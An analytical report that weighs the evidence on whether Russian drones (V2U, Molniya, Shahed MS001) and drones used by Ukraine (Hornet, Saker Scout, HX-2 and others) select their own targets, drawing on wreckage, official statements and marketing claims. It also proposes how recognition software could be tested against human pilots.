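A direct test would show the same recorded footage to the software, to rested pilots and to pilots at the end of a long shift. The footage should include civilian vehicles, decoys, wounded people and people surrendering. The testers would need other evidence of what each object was, because labels made by people watching the same video would include human mistakes. They could then set the software's threshold so that it found as many real targets as the pilots, and compare the false alarms. Another group of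 pilots should use the software's suggestions, since the combination may do better or worse than either alone.

Each group would have to judge roughly 600 civilian vehicles to reliably distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5 percent from one of 2 percent. Ukraine probably has enough footage of ordinary traffic, since more than 100,000 video streams pass through DELTA each month. Footage of surrenders will be much rarer, and the organisers would have to report those results separately, because even a complete failure to recognise surrenders would barely change an average over thousands of vehicles.

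## Russian drones reported to choose their own targets

Ukraine can test its own recognition software this way, but it has to judge Russian software from wreckage and how the drones behave in attacks. Since June 2025, Ukrainian officials have said that the V2U, some Molniya drones and a new version of the Shahed can choose what to hit. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

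### The V2U

The V2U is a small winged drone with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* traces it to an exhibition in Kazan in September 2024 and dates its first known combat use to February 2025 in the Sumy region. By mid-May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, who has inspected captured V2Us, estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day.

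Ukraine's military intelligence service published its own findings on 9 June. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the service as calling the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" the drone's key feature. The service was more careful about navigation, writing that the single satellite receiver "probably" meant Russia had given up on satellite navigation, according to LIGA.net's *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*. The claim about target selection needed a "probably" even more, because target selection is harder to infer from parts than navigation is. Calibre Defence said the next day that it was unclear what Russia had trained the drones to attack.

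A person can also fly the V2U manually over the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card in the drone. A captured V2U may therefore come from an attack in which a pilot made every decision.

Later V2Us seem to have lost this option. CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, while those from October and November had no means of outside communication. Nobody could have approved a target for the later drones during flight, but people could still have chosen one before launch by entering coordinates or loading a picture of a particular building.

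CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. It reports that the V2U runs a trained object detector, but also that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by class. Object detectors assign classes, so these statements conflict.

### Seven drones over a market

The best-known V2U attack took place in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported on 24 May 2025 that seven V2Us had formed a circle above it and then dived towards vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. He said that coloured markings on the wings helped the drones recognise one another.

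CSIS says the drones left a planned mission after they detected the vehicles and civilians, and treats this as a sign that they selected the targets themselves. But it does not explain how anyone knew what the planned mission was. An observer on the ground cannot see a mission plan, so someone would have had to read it from a drone's memory or learn it from the Russians. CSIS does acknowledge that the theory about the wing markings is an inference.

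The date also weakens the case, because the attack came before the interceptions of June and July, when V2Us still carried modems. An operator could have noticed the market through one drone's camera and directed the others there. Or people could have programmed all seven to gather above the village and dive on fixed points. Circling would fit either explanation, since the first drones to arrive would have to wait for the rest.

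If the drones did pick the vehicles, John Hardie, who wrote the Long War Journal article, suggests that the software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or that Russia may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. In the second case, the software would have worked as intended, and the people who chose the target classes would have made the decision that endangered the market.

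In September 2025, reports appeared that the V2U now flew without any link and had attacked groups of people. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, lists six articles from five days that month. Three of the headlines name Beskrestnov by his nickname, "Flash". The entry's software-written summary mentions attacks "at markets" but gives no place or date. It probably refers to Velykyi Burluk again, so it should not count as a second attack. The new information was that the V2U no longer had a link, which CSIS's account of the autumn wrecks supports.

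Beskrestnov also believed that Russia was using the daily flights to train the drone's software. Calibre Defence noted that this would work only if the Russians recovered the drones or received their data some other way, since a drone that explodes destroys its recordings. CSIS describes a reconnaissance version of the V2U that could bring data back, because it carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute.

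### The Shahed MS001

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range strike drone that Russia normally sends to fixed coordinates. In mid-2025, Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov wrote on LinkedIn that a new version, the MS001, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, he also said it could pick the most valuable of several targets.

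Klochkov's list of parts includes a radio modem, which he says is for sending data and communicating with other drones. The modem might also have carried commands from a person. He ended the post by complaining about how slowly Ukraine was developing and buying new weapons, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

Ukrainian military intelligence made a weaker claim about a drone of this series that Ukrainian forces shot down in the Sumy region in June 2025. It said the drone's infrared camera could help it recognise targets, navigate or act as a scout, according to Oleniak's *Ukraine's intelligence reveals stuffing of modernized Russian Shahed with camera and AI*. None of these uses requires the drone to select a target. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes apparently the same variant as having a video guidance system,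 but leaves open whether the computer was for terminal guidance or automatic target selection.

The wreck is good evidence that Russia was adding cameras and image processing to Shaheds, but it does not show that any had chosen a target by then.

### A Molniya with no antenna

The Molniya is a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025. The ordinary version uses terminal homing and follows a moving patch of contrast without identifying what kind of object it is.

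On 1 July 2026, the Russian news site Lenta.ru relayed a report by the Ukrainian official Beskrestnov that a Molniya drone had hit a Ukrainian target without a pilot controlling it. The drone carried a camera and a computer but no control antennas. Lenta.ru was only repeating Beskrestnov's account, so its article is not a Russian admission.

The missing antennas rule out piloting by radio, ordinary terminal homing and machine suggestion. That leaves either a long autonomous flight to a target people had chosen or an area search. Beskrestnov's expectation that most drones would soon search areas and attack by themselves was a prediction, not a finding from the wreck.

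In September, Lenta.ru reported him as saying that Russia was loading Molniyas with the "parameters" of certain buildings and vehicles. For a building, this could mean pictures of one house that people had selected. For vehicles, it more probably means a class of target, because few planners would have recent pictures of one truck and know where it would be when the drone arrived. The rest of his account is about visual navigation.

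### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer reports that Ukrainian investigators, officers and drone experts believe people had chosen the station and left the software to pick the exact object to hit, "most likely propane tanks".

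Investigators had more evidence than in any earlier case. According to Meduza, the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This supports the finding that the drones had no antennas. A drone that only received signals would also have transmitted nothing, but its operator would have had no picture to steer by.

The computer's memory was not encrypted. Officials said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of object the drone could recognise and attack, including propane tanks. That list of types is the best evidence of machine target selection in any of these cases. If people had entered the coordinates of a particular propane tank or loaded a picture of it, the software would not have needed to recognise propane tanks in general.

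But only Ukrainian officials have described the code. Journalists saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The officials may have read the code from that drone or from another in the same series. If Russia was testing these drones in the city from May, as Ukraine says, its developers may well have changed the software between flights.

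The three people died because the drone failed to clear a wall and crashed before it reached the petrol station. A drone flying to plain coordinates could have crashed in the same place, so the attack doesn't show that software decided to kill them, even if every statement about the code is correct. People decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and that decision put the three in danger.

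The choice that officials say was left to the software was also fairly narrow. At a station with four pumps and two tanks, it would have had six objects to choose from. Nobody has made public whether the software could attack only at the station. If it could attack any matching object along the way, it might have dived on a tank in someone's yard several streets earlier, and the drone would have been much closer to one that searches an area for targets.

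Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Dubow (2026) went further in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article that relies on the New York Times investigation, writing that the drone "determined targets on its own". This leaves out the people who chose the station. Dubow also suggested it might be the first Russian drone of its kind, although CSIS had already said this of the V2U. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS made a narrower claim to Kramer that this was the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

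Local air defence officials said that Russia had aimed these drones at military recruitment centres and at pumps and tanks at petrol stations. Hits on these targets would not show whether a person or the drone chose them, because they do not move and planners can find them on satellite pictures. A hit on a fuel lorry that arrived after the launch would be much better evidence that the drone chose its own target, provided that nobody had a link to it.

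### Developers and patents

In late November 2026, the Ukrainian investigative group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology news site AIN published a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. They report that Alexei Florov, a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros, told Russia's defence ministry in 2023 about talks with Stanislav Ashmanov's team on a guidance system for FPV drones. They also report that Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke publicly in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without GPS, and that his name later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment, searching for objects from pictures and guiding aircraft.

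This shows that Russian engineers have worked on each part of the problem for years. But a patent does not show that a method works or that any drone uses it. The study describes navigation without satellites, automatic lock-on and homing after a lost link as capabilities Russia already uses, but cites Ukrainian intelligence for drones and missiles that search for and choose their targets.

Kryzhanivska's summary, written a week or so later, leaves out this distinction. She states as fact that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that the systems run on a computer costing about $100. According to the study, that computer is enough for navigation and for homing on a target an operator has picked, but finding and classifying targets takes a more expensive one.

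Molfar and AIN also say Russia would want area search because it would let drones attack moving trucks far behind the front without a satellite link or a chain of radio relays. This is an advantage for a country without a network like Starlink.

The study argues that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter much, because the drones are cheap and numerous. That may be true if an army counts only the trucks it destroys. But if a quarter of 60 drones chose wrongly, 15 would attack something else, and launching more drones would increase that number.

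### The strikes on Kyiv in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, a Russian jet-powered drone hit a car park near the National Opera in Kyiv, burned more than a dozen cars and damaged the German embassy opposite. The next day another hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people, according to Vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report. The newspaper reported that Russia was increasingly attacking Kyiv with drones that detect targets automatically.

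Kryzhanivska also said the drones of 2 December had an autonomous guidance system. She linked this claim to an article by AIN, which had just published the study with Molfar. The study may explain who develops such technology, but it came out before the strike and contains no findings from the wreckage.

Beskrestnov gave the most specific account of what the drones do. In the Financial Times report, he said that a jammed drone is programmed either to keep looking for its target as long as it has fuel or to strike wherever it is. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) relays the same warning, along with Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them.

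Under the second program, nobody chooses the building below, and the software does not compare it with anything. This may be more dangerous to a city than area search with a narrow target class, although it needs no target recognition. Under the first program, the drone might be looking for the one building that people had assigned to it or for anything of a certain class, and Beskrestnov's account fits both possibilities.

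His account also implies that jamming still affects the drones. If they relied only on a camera and stored pictures, Ukrainian jammers could not have knocked them off target. They probably use a satellite signal or a radio link for part of the flight and switch to the onboard software when that signal or link fails.

There are two other explanations for accurate strikes on Kyiv. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes long-range drones with cameras and a mesh network, in which the drones relay each other's radio signals, so a person in Russia could watch the picture and steer. An expert interviewed by the news agency UNN on the day of the strike attributed the drones' success to better navigation. The attacks took place in daylight, which does not help decide between the explanations, because a human operator, visual navigation and target recognition all benefit from a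 clear picture.

The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones aimed at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. He believes Russia was using the city as a test range and learning from videos posted by residents where the drones had hit. This is plausible, but he says Russia was testing optical terminal guidance, which could mean the drones were homing on buildings that people had already chosen.

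### What wreckage can show

Suppose Russia launches three Molniya drones with identical cameras and computers and no antennas. Operators give the first the coordinates of a fuel tank, the second a picture of it, and the third an area in which to attack any fuel tank. All three hit the same fuel tank. Investigators who recover only the parts would find no difference between the drones, although only the third selected its target.

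Militarnyi reports that the Molniya, the V2U, the Shahed and an air-launched missile all carry the same model of Nvidia computer. In an invented example, 90 percent of drones that select targets have this computer, as do 80 percent of camera drones that only navigate or home in on a chosen target. If an investigator initially thought a drone was equally likely to belong to either group, finding the computer would raise the probability that it selects targets from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

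In the Molniya, the computer's price makes it slightly stronger evidence that the drone selects its own targets. CSIS puts the drone's original cost at about $300, and the computer costs a few hundred dollars, so adding one could double the price. Since cheaper computers can handle navigation and basic homing, the builders probably wanted this one to recognise objects. But object recognition also makes homing more reliable, so the computer does not prove that the drone selects its targets.

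The contents of the memory are much more useful than the parts.

| What investigators find | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and computer | The drone could process pictures | Whether it used them to navigate, home or select |
| Stored pictures of the ground | Navigation by camera | How the drone got its target |
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody approved the target in flight | Whether people chose it before launch |
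| A list of target classes | The drone could recognise such objects | Whether a match was enough to start an attack |
| A flight log with objects, scores and steering commands | What the drone selected on that flight | Whether people would have made the same choice |

Only a log would record what the software did in a particular attack. The officials Kramer quotes describe pictures and code from Zaporizhzhia, but no log. The explosion may also destroy a drone's memory, so the best-preserved computers come from drones that failed to explode, and investigators will often know less about the drones that killed people.

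A drone's behaviour can also be misleading. ZALA, which makes the Lancet, says the drone has hit fast sea drones, which could suggest that software controlled the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human pilot.

Many of these reports also rely on one person, Beskrestnov. He is the source for the circling V2Us, the Molniya of 1 July and the programs of the Kyiv drones. He has examined many drones himself, so he is better informed than most commentators, but he also advises Ukraine's president. If he has misunderstood how Russian software works, several cases would be weaker. The code from Zaporizhzhia is especially important partly because other investigators say they have read it.

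| Case | Best evidence that the drone selected its target | Main doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, May–July 2026 | Code with types of target, no antennas, no radio signals | Only officials have described the code; the fatal drone hit a wall first | Fairly strong for the design, weak for the fatal impact |
| V2Us without modems, autumn 2025 | No link, recognition software, intelligence statement | People may have chosen the targets before launch | Moderate |
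| Molniya reported on 1 July 2026 | Camera and computer but no antenna | No published findings from its memory | Weak to moderate |
| V2Us at Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | Seven drones circled, then dived on vehicles and people | The drones probably still had modems | Weak to moderate |
| Kyiv, 2 December 2026 | Officials and analysts describe automatic target detection | Better navigation or a human operator could explain the hits | Weak |
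| Shahed MS001, mid-2025 | A general's statement, a camera and a computer | It had a radio modem, and the camera had other possible uses | Weak |

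## Ukrainian drones sold with target recognition since 2023

Wreckage is the main evidence about target selection in Russian drones. For the drones Ukraine uses, there are also sales pages, ministry notices and interviews, but these often conflict on whether the operator or the drone selects the target, sometimes for the same aircraft.

### The Saker Scout

The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, was the first of these drones to attract wide attention. Ukraine's defence ministry approved it for military use in September 2023. *Ukraine's Armed Forces will use SAKER SCOUT drones with AI* (Mazurenko, 2023) quotes the ministry's description of a system that "independently recognises and records the coordinates of the enemy's equipment" and then sends the coordinates to a command post "for making the appropriate decision". In this account, the software finds and recognises vehicles, and people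 decide what to attack.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* credited the system with "AI-enabled target detection and engagement", although the article also said that separate FPV drones attack using the Scout's coordinates. In Espreso's *Saker Scout AI drone opens era of powerful changes on battlefield*, a military expert named Riabykh left out the command post, saying the Scout's main task was to enter a specified area, recognise a target and send attack drones there.

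New Scientist made the strongest claim that autumn. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the magazine reported that the Scout could also fly as an attack drone, with 3 kilograms of explosives and a range of 12 kilometres, and that Ukraine was already using it this way without an operator. New Scientist called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". The drone reportedly attacked only objects such as tanks, and there were no confirmed casualties.

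Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* called part of the alarm "somewhat spurious" because artillery shells also kill soldiers whom nobody has individually targeted. Shells do kill this way, but a gun crew still chooses where to aim, whereas the new claim was that software had picked the tank.

Little has come of it since. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapon on the battlefield in its later study. The Scout's maker, Twist Robotics, now describes it in a company profile as "a versatile platform for ISR, strike mission, and relay station for FPV kamikaze drones" (ISR is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The profile's description does not specify who selects the target.

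The company's newer products concentrate on navigation. Levytska's *Ukrainian company Twist Robotics develops visual navigation system for drones* (2026) gives a commercial reason, citing a Ukrainian industry association that blames electronic warfare for around 75 percent of small tactical drone losses. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils Saker Hunter drone with transport and strike capabilities* (2026) describes a successor that can scout, carry up to 5 kilograms or launch FPV drones. Its advertised autonomy is also in navigation.

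If a company's drone had reliably found and attacked tanks by itself in 2023, the company would probably have built its later products around that ability, unless Ukrainian rules stopped it. The attack mode may well have existed, and a unit may have tried it, but regular use looks unlikely.

### Ten thousand Hornets

The Hornet is a winged strike drone from Perennial Autonomy, the American company that makes the Bumblebee. It is unrelated to the Hornet that Destinus flew with Shield AI's software. According to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), Ukrainian units have flown it since spring 2025. In July 2025, the defence ministry signed a long-term production agreement with the company, then called Swift Beat. Khomenko traced the company to Eric Schmidt in *Ex-Google CEO's Covert Drone Company to Supply Ukraine With AI Weapons*.

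The Hornet fills a gap between short-range and long-range weapons. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War explains in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a republished France 24 investigation, that small FPV drones reach about 30 kilometres behind the front. Missiles and long-range drones hit refineries hundreds of kilometres away. Russian trucks could move fairly safely in the area between until the Hornet arrived.

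In September 2026, the defence publisher Janes reported that Ukraine had deployed more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used "AI guidance and targeting" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Both claims come from one unnamed defence source.

The number is hard to check. Ten thousand in three months would be more than 3,300 Hornets a month. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* cites a count by the analysis group Tochnyi of at least 288 mid-range strikes in March 2026, by drones of all types. Both figures could be right, since Ukraine was rapidly expanding these attacks, one strike may take several drones, and drones that crash or get shot down still count as deployed. The Janes figure is for targets "inside Russia", while the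 best-known Hornet videos come from occupied Ukraine. Total use may therefore be higher, or the source may have counted occupied territory as Russia.

The phrase "AI guidance and targeting" is less informative than the number, because it could describe a drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres to a truck the pilot picked, software that proposes trucks to an operator, or software that picks a truck itself. Janes' own reference book says the Hornet has "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", a description that does not include target selection.

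### Who picks the truck

While the link to the operator works, a person appears to choose the target. Shumlianskyi, who drew on Russian studies of wrecks and on media reports, writes that the operator sees on-screen prompts naming the types of object found and "independently decides which target to engage". The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes a smaller role, in which the software ranks the targets and the operator "only has to confirm the suggested choice". Azov, the Ukrainian corps that posts many of the Hornet videos, credits its "pilots" with patrolling the roads. In the videos, a red square appears around a truck before the drone dives.

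Hornets reportedly lock on at 300 to 500 metres and cruise at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour. At 110 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 10 to 16 seconds, so the operator may not have long to check the target. The software may mark trucks before lock-on, and the operator can circle back for another look, at some risk of losing the drone.

The Insider also writes that the software looks for details such as V and Z markings and the black licence plates of Russian military vehicles. These would be strong evidence of a military vehicle if the drone could see them in time. At 300 metres, however, a camera that spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels would show a standard plate only two or three pixels wide and less than one pixel high. Without a lens that gives a narrower view, the drone would have to choose trucks mostly by size and shape, which civilian trucks share.

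The accounts differ on what a Hornet does after its link fails. According to The Insider, a Hornet that loses contact "selects a target and attacks it on its own". This is the clearest statement that the drone itself chooses a target, but the article gives no source for it. The surrounding passage closely resembles Shumlianskyi's article from three months earlier and gives the same lock distances and dive heights, but the earlier article doesn't contain this claim.

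Barros told France 24 that the Hornet can "independently select its target" even without a connection to the pilot, but said the precise role of AI in the drone's operation remained unclear. Euromaidan Press writes that the onboard AI spots targets and steers to the strike "all by itself", and that many Hornets are apparently programmed to look for trucks. Trench Art, a military newsletter, says only that the software recognises military targets and can still steer to a hit after the operator loses contact. That would require only terminal homing on a truck the operator had already picked.

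The most detailed Russian account comes from Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) ("Myth of 'smart AI' in Ukraine's Hornet drone dispelled"), he says the Hornet flies a set distance to a road, turns along it and switches on its recognition system, which then looks for the types of object in its database. If the drone attacks what it finds without human approval, this is area search along a strip of road, but Kuzyakin doesn't describe that last step in the article.

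Kuzyakin had been blunter in July. Feshchuk (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* ("Expert explains how American Hornet drones are guided"), reports his view that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to code, so a Hornet could attack a civilian bus, even one full of children. The Russian state media article opens by stating as fact that Hornets target civilian buses, but the quotation only warns that this could happen. Kuzyakin had a reason to make the drone look reckless in July and unimpressive in October, and he doesn't explain in either interview how he knows what the software does.

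Some Hornets also carry Starlink satellite terminals. Kuzyakin says in Lenta.ru's *Задачи Starlink в американской «машине-убийце» объяснили* (2026) ("Purpose of Starlink in American 'killing machine' explained") that Ukraine uses them to "peek" at the drones at work. But Starlink carries data in both directions, so if operators can watch the picture, they may also be able to choose the truck or call off the dive. A terminal on the wreck is therefore at least as consistent with a person choosing the target as with the drone choosing it.

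Perennial Autonomy could settle much of this, but it declined to comment when France 24 asked about the Hornet's piloting system. The Ukrainian army did not reply to France 24. In April 2026, a source close to the company told Janes, while discussing the Bumblebee, that the company opposes fully autonomous target selection. That position is general enough to cover the Hornet, but the source was unnamed, so nobody can hold the company to it.

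It is fairly well established that the Hornet recognises vehicles, shows them to an operator and can finish a dive without further control. It is unclear what it does if the link fails before the operator has picked a target. It could fly on and wait for the link to return, destroy itself, since Shumlianskyi reports a programmable self-destruct mode, or attack the first vehicle it recognises with enough confidence. The units flying it may be able to choose between these settings, in which case several of the conflicting accounts could be true of different flights.

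Strike videos can't settle the question, because a unit can publish only footage that reached it, and footage from drones that lost their link early is missing. Reports of drones changing targets do not help much either. Shumlianskyi notes that some Hornets broke off from their first target and attacked infantry, and suggests that teams who shoot at drones may be on a list of priority targets. But an operator who saw soldiers firing at the drone might have made the same switch.

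At this scale, even a rare fallback to machine selection would matter. If 5 percent of 10,000 Hornets lost their link before an operator had chosen a target, and the software then chose one, there would be 500 attacks with machine selection in three months, compared with the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut. On a road that civilians also use, Russian jamming could then cut off the only person able to stop a drone from attacking a bus.

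### The HX-2 and other products

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a strike drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. When Helsing announced the drone in December 2024, it advertised the HX-2's ability to search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal or a continuous data connection. The company also said that a human operator stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions.

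The word "re-identify" in that claim implies that someone identified the target before. If so, the HX-2 finds a chosen object again, as in the V-BAT and D4 trial. "Search for" is looser and could cover a new target. Nobody can be on the loop without a connection, so for a drone with no link, the promise about the operator holds only if that person made the critical decisions earlier. The Ukrainian pilot who described the HX-2 to DW said that the software selects the target and the pilot confirms it, but that applies only when the confirmation reaches the drone.

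The GOGOL-M is a Ukrainian carrier drone with a 6-metre wingspan. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Forbes* report, it flies up to 300 kilometres and releases two smaller drones that "identify and destroy targets without human control". It is probably the carrier that Fedorov announced in May 2025, whose autonomy the Institute for the Study of War found unclear. "Without human control" could mean only that nobody steers the smaller drones. The phrase would apply whether people had given them a picture of one parked aircraft or told them to attack any aircraft on an airfield.

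The founder of X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that the company had trained software to search for and identify a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls. A depot may have a dozen tanks, so the software might choose which one to hit after people have chosen the depot. Ukrainian officials describe almost the same division of work between people and software in the Russian drone sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

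Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, automates a different choice: which drone attacks and when. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, a person marks the area to attack, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position, and the armed drones coordinate the attack among themselves. The timing can affect whether passers-by are hurt, but if the marked area is a single trench, people have still selected the target.

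### What the sales words mean

"Detects" refers to finding, one of the seven steps in an attack, and "recognises" and "identifies" both refer to another, recognising. "Locks" means the software will keep following one object, whether a person or the software chose it. "Engages" covers closing in and striking. NORDA's Underdog module displays the word "ENGAGE" only after the pilot has selected the lock.

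The word "autonomous" does not specify which step of a strike the drone performs itself. DroneXL (2026) uses the heading "Autonomous Strike Drones" for the work of the Ukrainian firms The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, but explains that an operator spots the target and the drone flies the final approach. The firms themselves can be more careful with the term. Taganskyi of Odd Systems told Resilience Media that a fully autonomous drone was the "ultimate goal", and that for now the company wanted to help new pilots catch a target and complete difficult manoeuvres.

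A product can therefore detect, recognise, lock and engage autonomously while a person may still select every target, because none of these five words covers selecting or approving. A buyer or a journalist can look for a sentence stating that a person or the software "selects", "chooses" or "confirms" the target, and then ask whether it still applies when the link is down. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* states that operators kept "human-on-the-loop command authority" throughout the flights of the Destinus Hornet. This statement is clear, but it describes a series of demonstrations and doesn't guarantee the same authority under jamming.

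Merlin Hipp of the German company Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that its software identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, and showed vehicles on a computer with a score above each. These scores measure the software's confidence. Identifications scored at 90 percent are correct 90 percent of the time only if someone has tested the software and adjusted its scores to match the results.

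Headlines tend to describe automation one or two steps closer to the strike than the articles themselves do. The full headline of Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's article adds "already without an operator" to "found it, hit it", but the user quoted in the article describes software that draws a square around a target. The web address of Forces News' *AI-controlled swarms tipped to be the future of drone warfare* contains the words "pick their own targets", but in the text, Swarmer's drones choose the moment to attack.

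| Product | Claim | Human role stated | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout | Ministry: "independently recognises" equipment. New Scientist: also attacks alone | Ministry: command post decides | No confirmed casualties from the attack mode |
| Hornet | Janes: "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets" | Operator chooses or confirms while linked; accounts conflict after that | Videos and wrecks support recognition and homing, but not selection after a lost link |
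| HX-2 | Helsing: can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a signal | Operator "in or on the loop" | A Ukrainian pilot says the pilot confirms the target |
| GOGOL-M | Its small drones "identify and destroy targets without human control" | None after release, if taken literally | The Institute for the Study of War found its autonomy unclear |
| X-Drone software | Hunts for and hits a stationary target | No pilot during the attack | Only the founder's account |
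| Swarmer software | Drones settle who attacks and when | A person marks the area | Press reports of regular combat use |

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Companies gain customers and investors by sounding ahead of their rivals, but front-line results often disappoint. In *Forbes* (2025), a Euromaidan Press summary of a different magazine report, developers claim hit rates of 80 percent, while the commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit describes mixed results. According to its headline, human pilots are better. The New York Times calls the idea of a killer robot "vague and prone to hype". In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets.

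Sometimes the advertised ability is real but the army doesn't use it. A researcher interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that a unit could combine a chip that recognises targets with one that flies the drone, so that the drone could find and attack targets by itself. Ukrainian forces did not allow this because the software still made too many mistakes and raised too many false alarms. A maker's claim that a drone is capable of full autonomy and soldiers' reports that a person decides can therefore both be true.

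Companies also have good reasons to understate their drones' autonomy. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and engage targets without people, and it has backed United Nations resolutions that stress the human role. A company that announced such a system would embarrass Ukraine, its main customer. Perennial Autonomy also has an American customer to consider. Janes (2026) reports that a US contract awarded in May 2026 could bring orders of up to $500 million for the Bumblebee, the Hornet and the Merops interceptor, though by early July nobody had ordered anything under it. Schmidt has also publicly stressed the need for human oversight.

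Perennial Autonomy's refusal to comment is weak evidence of a hidden autonomous mode, because military secrecy could explain it equally well. The company does not publish even the Hornet's basic specifications, and outside estimates of the drone's price range from under €5,000 to $11,000. Disclosing what a Hornet does after losing its link would also tell Russian jammer crews whether jamming the link early can save a targeted truck.

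These incentives could change quickly. At the London press event where Kokhanovskyy described the ten quadcopters, other officials indicated that the government was talking to defence companies about loosening the rules, according to Tom's Hardware. If it does, makers may start to advertise machine selection openly, and some of the drones they advertise could be running the same software as before.

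## Official plans and what has been delivered

In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, told the Kyiv Security Forum that building more drones would no longer solve Ukraine's problem. He said both armies had reached the limit of existing control technology. Mazurenko's *Head of Zelenskyy's Office reveals Ukraine is preparing technological "presents" for Russians* quotes him as calling for "autonomous systems capable of independently identifying targets and manoeuvring". Budanov said Ukraine had already developed some and suggested they would be used against Russia "very soon".

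A drone can identify targets independently and still leave the selection to a person. On the Azov Corps' drones in late 2025, for example, software marked vehicles and an operator chose among them. In the official account, *Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes* (Office of the President of Ukraine, 2026), Budanov also asked for new ways to transmit control signals, which would matter less if he expected drones to attack without people. His remarks are good evidence that a very senior official wants drones to do more target recognition on board, but weak evidence of a plan for area search.

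### Ukraine's promises and their dates

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wants computer vision and AI on 100 percent of front-line drones, but has set no date. It could meet this goal without any drone choosing a target, because computer vision includes software that only steadies the camera picture or checks the drone's position against a map.

The ministry opened its Defense AI Center, known as A1, in March 2026 with British support. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, listed its priorities in a post relayed in Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense minister outlines key priorities for A1 Defense AI Center*. One is to join drones and ground robots in a single network that carries out missions with "minimal human involvement". This could mean fewer people or fewer human decisions. One operator might approve every target for ten drones, which would free nine pilots for other work, or the drones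 might attack whatever they recognise without anyone approving the target.

A1's head, Danylo Tsvok, has given a timetable that is mostly about command. He predicted in Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) that if the fighting continues, Ukraine and Russia will be waging a "war of operating systems" within three to five years. He meant networks that gather data from the whole front and recommend decisions to commanders at every level. In April he had told the Associated Press (2026) that full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years away.

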